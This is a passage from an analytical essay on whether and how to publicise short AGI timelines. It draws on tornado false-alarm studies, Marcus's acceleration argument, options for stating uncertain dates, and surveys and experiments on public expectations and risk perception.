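which means that p must be greater than D / (B + D). If D is a tenth of B, any chance above about 9% justifies a warning. If D is as large as B, the chance has to be above 50%. Two people who agree on the probability of AGI by 2028 can therefore disagree about whether to publicise it, and much of their disagreement will be about how much damage false alarms do.

### What false alarms did to weather warnings

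American tornado warnings are a useful comparison because about three-quarters of them are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in regions with higher false-alarm rates, even after they controlled for the tornadoes' frequency and intensity and for how far ahead the warnings came. Residents there may have ignored more warnings, but casualty figures don't show how people responded.

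Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed residents within a month of a storm. People were less likely to have taken precautions in counties with higher false-alarm rates, with the odds about 18% lower for each additional ten percentage points. Yet most respondents believed that false alarms were rare, although over half of the warnings in most areas were false. False alarms seem unlikely to discourage people who barely noticed them. Trainor and colleagues advise caution about the result, which some other difference between the counties might explain.

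A larger study found no such effect. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed over 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found that the actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people reported taking precautions. Those who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report taking them. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning, while 38% said they would second-guess it. Lim and colleagues conclude that worries about complacency "may be overblown", though respondents may have described themselves as more responsible than they are.

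LeClerc and Joslyn, at the University of Washington, ran an experiment on whether false alarms make people less likely to comply with warnings. PreventionWeb presents their result as evidence that they do. Lim and colleagues describe the effect as only moderate, and add that reducing the number of false alarms did not significantly improve compliance. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, warnings in the experiment worked best when they gave a probability.

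Failing to warn also has a downside. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* contrasts the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière in the Caribbean with the failures to warn before eruptions at Nevado del Ruiz, Ontake and Whakaari. The feared eruption at La Soufrière never came, but later assessments called the evacuation justified. The failures to warn have drawn lasting criticism.

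These studies suggest that false alarms sometimes reduce people's response, but less reliably than the fable implies. Applying them to AI is difficult, and some of the differences make a missed AGI date look more damaging:

- People in the southeastern United States know that tornadoes are real, whereas nobody has seen AGI.
- Residents don't seem to keep count of false tornado warnings, and the weather service doesn't announce them. Newspapers will certainly notice when 2027 ends.
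- Sheltering takes a few minutes. The precautions people propose for AI, such as pausing its development, could cost billions of dollars.

Other differences suggest that a missed date would be less damaging. A storm that misses a town is gone, but AI will probably be more capable a year after a missed date, so the next warning will come with new evidence. People may also see a missed date as a near miss if AI has already done something alarming, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Many of Trainor's respondents distinguished a reasonable warning that did not come true from one with no basis.

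The research therefore doesn't show that publishing a short timeline would do enough damage to justify withholding it. It gives forecasters better reason to state a probability and explain their evidence than to stay silent. The explanation would also help listeners tell a reasonable false alarm from a baseless one.

### The acceleration argument

In his March 2026 essay, Marcus accused people who warn of imminent AGI of scoring an own goal. He reasons as follows:

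1. They told the public and officials that large language models would soon change the world.
2. This gave AI companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that the technology was vital to the nation.
3. Investors made the companies rich, and governments became determined to have the technology, even for war.
4. So the warnings sped up the development that many of these people wanted to slow.

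Marcus's main example is a dispute between Anthropic and Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon. Amodei resisted letting the government use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without human control. Hegseth reacted angrily, and OpenAI signed a contract instead. Marcus thinks Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part" because of the hype, which the warnings had often made worse. He also cites the wealth AI companies have gained by promising AGI, which they haven't yet delivered.

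This evidence fits the argument but doesn't test it. Marcus quotes no investor or official who acted because of a forecast. Hegseth might have wanted the same access to a useful military tool even if nobody had mentioned AGI, and investors could see that the companies' revenue was growing rapidly. Executives were also predicting early dates, so investors would have heard such predictions even if no independent forecaster had published any.

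Safety advocates have had the same argument among themselves. In one forum debate, a commenter asked why they try to convince the public that AGI is near, since investors who believe this but don't worry about the danger will rush to invest. A researcher whose own paper had raised this concern replied that venture capitalists mostly wanted to fund start-ups that build on existing models, because few had enough money to invest in the leading AI companies. The researcher hadn't noticed Nvidia's share price jump after publishing the paper, and had found that people who took short timelines seriously almost always came to care about the risk. One share price is a crude test, though, and the researcher admitted that people who were already worried might be more likely to get in touch.

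The founding of OpenAI is better evidence that warnings accelerate AI development. Valentine thinks the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation in his community, played a key role in inspiring Musk to create the company. But Musk's and Altman's early warnings were about how dangerous AI would be, not how soon it would arrive. If they show that warnings backfire, then undated warnings backfire too, and leaving out the year wouldn't help.

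The size of the effect matters too. Suppose a company's spending on computing power doubles every year, and publicity adds 10% to its budget. The company then reaches any given level of spending about seven weeks earlier. That speedup could be acceptable if the same publicity led governments to start preparing two years sooner. The effect would be much worse if the forecast started a race between countries, because a race could make spending grow faster every year.

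Marcus makes both the acceleration argument, which depends on people believing the forecast, and the crying-wolf argument, which depends on them ceasing to believe it. These are consistent, because investors may act on a forecast this year and voters may dismiss the forecasters five years later. But he also thinks the early dates are wrong. Readers who agree have an easy reason to stop publicising them, whereas someone who sincerely expects AGI by 2030 needs better evidence of harm before keeping quiet about it.

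### Ways to present an uncertain date

Ord recommends giving a wide range of dates. He told Robert Wiblin in August 2026 that his median for transformative AI was 2038 but he couldn't rule it out within nine months. In *Broad Timelines* he put the middle 80% of his forecast between 3 and 100 years away. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

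The obvious drawback of a wide range is vagueness. In the discussion of *Broad Timelines*, one reader said that most people seemed to find even "between 2030 and 2040" "pathetically vague". Another suggested giving three numbers, the 25% point, the median and the 75% point, as American colleges do for applicants' test scores. The first reader thought this would confuse over 90% of people. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AGI before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. That is short and clear, but "can't rule out" could mean 3% or 40%, the same weakness Kent found in "serious possibility". A range also lets officials plan for whichever date suits them, which Ord warns against.

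Authors could set a story later than their median forecast. The table shows the probability that each date would pass without AGI, according to Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast.

| Date in the title | Chance that it passes without AGI |
|---|---|
| January 2029 | 72% |
| During 2030 (his median) | about 50% |
| January 2033 | 37% |
| January 2037 | 24% |

He would have had to set the story in 2036 to reduce the risk of embarrassment to about one in four. Readers could then easily conclude that they had ten years to prepare, when he thought there was a 28% chance they had less than three. A story set that far ahead is also harder to write, because the leading companies, the government and the technology may all have changed. One of the scenario's co-authors defended using the most likely year, provided it falls roughly between the forecaster's 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors are open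 about the choice.

Forecasters can also name conditions instead of dates. One commenter on Valentine's post expected growth in computing power to slow substantially by around 2030 if transformative AI hadn't arrived, and so preferred to review the situation in 2032 or 2034. That choice is less arbitrary than 2028 because it is tied to a cause of progress. But a condition has to be observable, and one that is easy to observe may measure the wrong thing. Ord gives the example of AI that can replace people in 99% of remote jobs. The date when this happens could depend on a few jobs that people reserve for humans for legal or personal reasons, which would make it a poor measure of the danger.

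Prominent revisions correct the record, and the UCL Warning Research Centre's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) says transparency can reduce scepticism after a false alarm. However, every revision gives newspapers another chance to report a failure, and a date that keeps moving back will sound like Valentine's Shepard tone. He also pointed out that if AI 2027 doesn't come true, its supporters could say the warning prevented it. Forecasters can guard against both problems by saying in advance what evidence would change their minds and what they would expect to see if the warning had worked, such as a law or an agreement between companies that visibly slowed development.

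The last option is to give no dates. One campaigner for a pause in AI development argues that a pause makes sense whether AGI is two years away or ten, so its supporters don't need a date. The same campaigner complains that people abandon good projects that would produce results in 2029 for worse ones that they can finish sooner. But politicians have many other problems and can easily put off acting on a danger that has no date. If independent forecasters stop giving dates, the public will mostly hear dates from company leaders, who rarely show their reasoning.

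### One forecast written in two ways

Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast could be shortened to "AGI in 2030". Ord thinks almost everyone who heard "four years" would take it to mean three to five. This is how it looks as a range with probabilities:

> There is a 28% chance that AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before January 2029, and a 35% chance that it will do so in the following four years. There is a 37% chance that it will take longer or never happen.

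The next version uses a condition instead. It combines the 20-fold speed-up that Kokotajlo later gave for full automation of coding with the roughly one-year gap between his January medians for that milestone and AGI. That gap is only a rough guide to how long he thought it would take to get from one to the other.

> AI will probably match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks roughly a year after it makes programmers at the leading AI companies about 20 times as productive. In August 2026 it was making them about twice as productive.

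A journalist could still turn the range into "AGI by 2029", but anyone who checked would see that the forecaster thought this unlikely. If January 2029 passed without AGI, he could fairly say that he had put the chance of that at 72%. The conditional version has no date that could pass. It would give people some notice if companies published reliable figures for the speed-up, but current estimates range from almost nothing to about fourfold. Governments also couldn't use it to work out how soon they need a law ready. For that, officials need the probabilities, especially the 28% chance that AGI arrives before the next president takes office.

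## What the public expects and what changes it

Whether publicising an early date is wise depends partly on how the public responds. Most polls on AI measure how worried people are, and only a few measure what they expect to happen and when.

### What Swedes expect

*When Will AI Transform Society* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports one of the few surveys to ask for dates. The respondents were 1,026 adults in Sweden, about a quarter of the random sample invited between June and October 2024. They said whether AI will lead to each of six developments, and those who answered "will" then chose a period, from less than a year to more than 20 years.

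| Development | Within 10 years | Later | Will not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57.3% | 25.3% | 17.4% |
| Major increase in unemployment | 27.8% | 13.1% | 59.1% |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 27.8% | 10.9% | 61.3% |
| Major improvement in living standards | 20.2% | 20.1% | 59.7% |
| AI that does all types of jobs as well as humans | 13.1% | 15.2% | 71.6% |
| Superintelligence beyond human control | 9.5% | 24.5% | 66.1% |

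In the Swedish study, 28% of respondents thought machines would match people at all jobs. Nearly half of that group expected it within ten years, and only about a fifth chose more than 20, so the figures don't support the abstract's claim that Swedes put AGI more than 20 years away. Swedes seem to disagree mainly about whether it will happen at all.

The 28% is a share of respondents, not a probability. The survey offered only two answers, so someone who thought the event 40% likely had to say it would not happen. If every Swede had put the chance at 40%, nobody would have said they expected it.

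More people expected uncontrollable superintelligence (34%) than expected machines that could do every job (28%). The same people answered both questions, so at least one in twenty must think that AI will escape human control but still be unable to do some jobs. These views can be consistent, because "all types of jobs" includes hairdressing and childcare. Fors Connolly and colleagues also point out that their question about jobs resembles AI Impacts' question about full automation, for which researchers gave much later dates than for HLMI. They suspect that the wording made Swedes more sceptical too.

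People who expected one development early tended to expect others early, even when the developments had little in common. The expected dates for medical breakthroughs and uncontrollable superintelligence, for example, had a correlation of 0.42. Many respondents may therefore have answered from a general impression of how fast AI is moving. Education made no clear difference to the dates, and people who rated their own knowledge of AI highly expected superintelligence only slightly later.

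### Does the American public expect AI sooner than experts do?

An earlier American survey had very different results. In *High-level machine intelligence*, published in 2019 by the AI governance research group GovAI, the median respondent gave a 54% chance that such machines would exist by 2028. When GovAI combined the answers using the method AI Impacts had used for researchers, the public's forecast reached a 50% chance in 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers.

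The two surveys defined the event differently. GovAI asked about machines that beat the median person at almost all economically relevant tasks, an easier target than AI Impacts' HLMI. GovAI doubts that this difference explains a 35-year gap, partly because a small 2017 pilot gave similar results using what GovAI describes as the researchers' definition. But the pilot wording GovAI quotes is about computers with "the intelligence of an average human being", a much lower bar than AI Impacts', so the pilot can't rule out the definition as a cause.

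The answer format probably matters too. People who have no idea whether an event will happen may well answer "50%", which pulls the median towards the middle of the scale. In the Swedish survey, they would have had to choose between "will" and "will not". The surveys were also conducted in different countries, six years apart, which may have affected the answers, but nobody can use the published results to separate these causes.

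In more recent American forecasts, by contrast, members of the public generally expect slower progress than experts do. These forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, which includes about 1,400 members of the public. Many of them were keen participants in earlier research, and their answers are weighted to match the US population.

| Question | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
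| US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 10% | 18% |
| US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars at the end of 2030 | 12% | 20% |
| Longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Year when the 80% time horizon reaches eight hours | 2037 | 2030 |

The 2030 forecasts come from Wladawsky-Berger's summary and the other two from the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey.

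The public may give lower forecasts than experts on these questions because they ask about quantities with a known current value, and people who know little about the subject may not move far from it. For example, self-driving cars made 0.27% of ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. The gap therefore does not show that the public has gone from expecting AI sooner than experts to expecting it later. It disappeared on LEAP's question about what share of the panel would judge progress to be rapid, which had no starting value. The public's average answer was 26%, slightly above the experts' 23%. Someone with no opinion might have split the panel evenly between slow, moderate and rapid.

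The institute's write-up gives dates for AGI from experts and superforecasters but none from the public, so it doesn't show which group expects AGI first. To compare the groups fairly, researchers have to give them the same question and the same answer options. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts from economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) compares AI researchers' and the public's estimates of the chance that AI will have experiences of its own by various dates. The estimates for 2060 are close, at about 57% for researchers and 59% for the public. But this is an unusual subject, because knowing how to build an AI system may not help anyone judge whether it feels anything.

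### "Moderate" and "significant" risks

In other polls, respondents rate likelihood in words. Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico in mid-September 2026. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The Blaze reported that more than half "believe that AI platforms could wipe out humanity".

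That is correct only because "could" covers all three answers, which add up to 63%. "Moderate risk" is also at least as vague as Kent's "serious possibility". Some people would call a 5% chance of extinction moderate and others would call it enormous, because "risk" covers both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The poll therefore doesn't show whether the typical American is more or less worried than the median AI researcher, who gave a 5% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment in AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

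### Menon and Zhang's experiment with dates

Polls can show what people expect, but it takes an experiment to show whether a forecast changes those expectations. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug*, Menon and Zhang (2025) randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to cause job losses, each with a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060). The text listed occupations at risk, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The control group read no forecast.

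Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for various policies.

| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Worry about job loss, by date | Earlier dates generally did not increase it; only the 2060 text raised it significantly |
| Worry about unemployment caused by technology, all three texts combined | Modest increase over the control group |
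| Expected date of automation | Somewhat earlier after reading a forecast, but the 2026 text did not change it much |
| Support for universal basic income, limits on automation or retraining | No significant change |

Reading any forecast made people slightly more worried, but a nearer date didn't add to the effect. This suggests that predicting "AGI by 2028" would not produce more support for regulation than predicting "AGI by 2050".

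Even UC Merced's own publicity for the study, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), reports this result inconsistently. It says near the top that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but further down that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry. The second statement matches the study's abstract.

UC Merced reports one possible explanation, that 2060 seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* adds that the worry was about job loss within the next decade. That makes the result stranger, because a forecast for 2060 gives little reason to worry about 2034. Credibility could still explain it if people ignored the date and remembered only that experts took automation seriously. But Menon and Zhang didn't measure how credible each text seemed, so this is a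 guess.

The apparent difference between the 2060 and 2026 texts may also be due to chance. The published summaries give which effects were statistically significant but not how large they were. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and a difference between two groups' percentages would have a margin of error of up to 5.6 points. If the 2060 text raised the share of worried people by 6 points and the 2026 text raised it by 4, only the first result would be significant, yet the 2-point gap between the texts could easily be chance. For the same reason, the experiment makes a large effect of early dates unlikely but can't rule out a small one.

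The experiment's timing also matters. In March 2024, few people had seen AI do long tasks by itself, so a forecast for 2026 may have sounded absurd. The same text could be more persuasive after the events of 2026. The control group had also lived through more than a year of news about ChatGPT, so the experiment measured what one more forecast added to those they had already heard.

If the result holds, it weakens one argument for publicising early dates, because an early warning does less good to offset the harm of a false alarm. But it provides little evidence about officials or company leaders, who may respond to a date that the general public ignores.

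### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

In three experiments published in the journal PNAS in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. About 10,800 people in the United States and Britain took part. Some read headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity's survival, others read about immediate harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and others read about AI's benefits.

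The headlines about extinction made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about immediate harms, which worried participants much more in any case. Because the samples were large, this null result is more convincing than one from a small study. It is strong evidence against the simplest version of the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms.

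The critics might reply that they were worried about the attention of institutions, which is limited. A survey respondent can tick "very concerned" for two dangers, but a parliamentary committee that spends its morning on extinction has less time to discuss discrimination. To test that, researchers would need to look at how newspapers use their space, which bills legislators take up, or where foundations send their money.

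### The Harvard audience

Both of those experiments used short texts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) studied people who had heard the case for AI extinction risk at length. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard in March 2026 for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who works in Harvard's physics department, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13 minutes.

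Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven bands for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded". Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

This makes the change sound bigger than it was. The figures are the midpoints of two neighbouring bands, 40–60% and 60–80%, so a few changed answers can move the median by 20 points if the middle person is close to the edge of a band. The mean rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and six moved down.

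| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers seem to have changed their minds most, as one would expect if the arguments were new to them. The fall among experts comes from two people. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, and someone who has just spent an hour hearing unfamiliar arguments may rate their earlier knowledge lower. That could produce some of the pattern even if newcomers were no easier to persuade.

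The audience was far from typical. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 70% of American voters who were given the same statement in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. People who choose to attend a talk about a book with that title may also respond to it differently from people who would never go.

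The study also had no control group. Attendees had just listened to a speaker argue for a high number, and some may have raised theirs out of politeness or because they guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Anonymous answers reduce this pressure but don't remove it. Soares has a stake in the result, since he co-wrote the book, gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and his institute exists to warn people about this danger. Kestin and Soares note that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, and take this as a sign of genuine belief change. But people swept along by a good speaker would probably feel more confident too.

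A better design would survey a random half of the audience only before the talk and the other half only after it, so that nobody would have to remember or defend an earlier answer. A follow-up a month later would show whether the change lasted. The study does show that an hour's discussion can change some willing listeners' views, at least for that evening. This doesn't contradict Menon and Zhang's finding, because they tested the effect of a date rather than a long argument about danger.

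### Did opinion move in September 2026?

Warnings about AI were unusually intense in September 2026, and included Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for AI development to slow down. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that finished on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

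The evidence that they changed their minds is much weaker. In the same poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest figure since Reuters/Ipsos first asked in March. If the August poll had a similar number of respondents to this one (1,277), sampling error alone could produce a change of nearly 4 points. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. It also found that 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. Both polls could be right if people became more worried about society or extinction without expecting their own daily lives to get worse.

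The polling firm YouGov reported larger shifts in opinion. In September it published *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of warnings. The clearest figures cover a longer period. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If people had only been reacting to more capable AI or louder warnings, both groups should have become more worried. The split suggests that politics affects how people receive the warnings, perhaps because Donald Trump opposes slowing AI down. Because the two readings are three years apart, they can't show how events in September affected opinion.

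Even if opinion did move in September, comparing the August and September polls could not show why. Between the two polls, Americans heard about Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence. They had also learned over the summer about the attack on Hugging Face, and candidates in the midterm elections were arguing about data centres.

A pollster already interviewing people when Coxon resigned on 8 September could do better by comparing those who answered just before with those who answered just after. The two groups would differ in little except whether they could have heard the news. The comparison still wouldn't separate the effect of Coxon's posts from that of the coverage of them, and it works only if early respondents resemble late ones.

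Comparing polls from different firms is even less reliable, because the wording changes the answer so much. These four results all appeared within about a month:

- 48% wanted a pause in AI development to reduce the risks, according to The Blaze.
- 55% said slowing development would be a good thing, in the Reuters/Ipsos poll.
- 64% said AI was developing too fast, in the AP-NORC poll behind the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).
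- 77% wanted companies either to slow down or to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll.

A reader who saw only the first and last of these could think support for slowing AI had jumped 29 points in two weeks. The polls are much more consistent on the general direction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

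### Repeated warnings and missed dates

People who follow the news hear dozens of forecasts over several years, but Menon and Zhang's participants read only one. Repetition could make a claim more familiar and believable, or it could make people tired of it. LEAP offers limited evidence on this. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, using a ten-level scale with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Over those nine months, the public's average rose by 0.07, from 7.18 to 7.25, while the superforecasters' rose by 0.39. The public seems to have barely reacted to a period of rapid progress, but the institute didn't record which forecasts people had heard, and the period ended before the September warnings.

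These experiments also didn't test what happens when a predicted date passes, which is what the crying-wolf argument is about. Menon and Zhang may have accidentally set up such a test. In March 2024, they randomly assigned some participants to read that experts expected transformative AI in 2026, and others to read that experts expected it in 2060. The year 2026 is nearly over, and AI has not replaced workers across the professions the text listed. If the researchers can still reach both groups, they could show them a new forecast and see whether the 2026 group trusts it less.

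Few participants will remember a short text from almost three years ago, so the researchers would probably have to remind them of it. A new experiment could do the same thing more directly by showing people a real forecast that failed before asking them about a current one. Half could see only the failed date, and the other half could also see the probability originally given for it. That would test whether stating a 28% chance in advance protects a forecaster's credibility.
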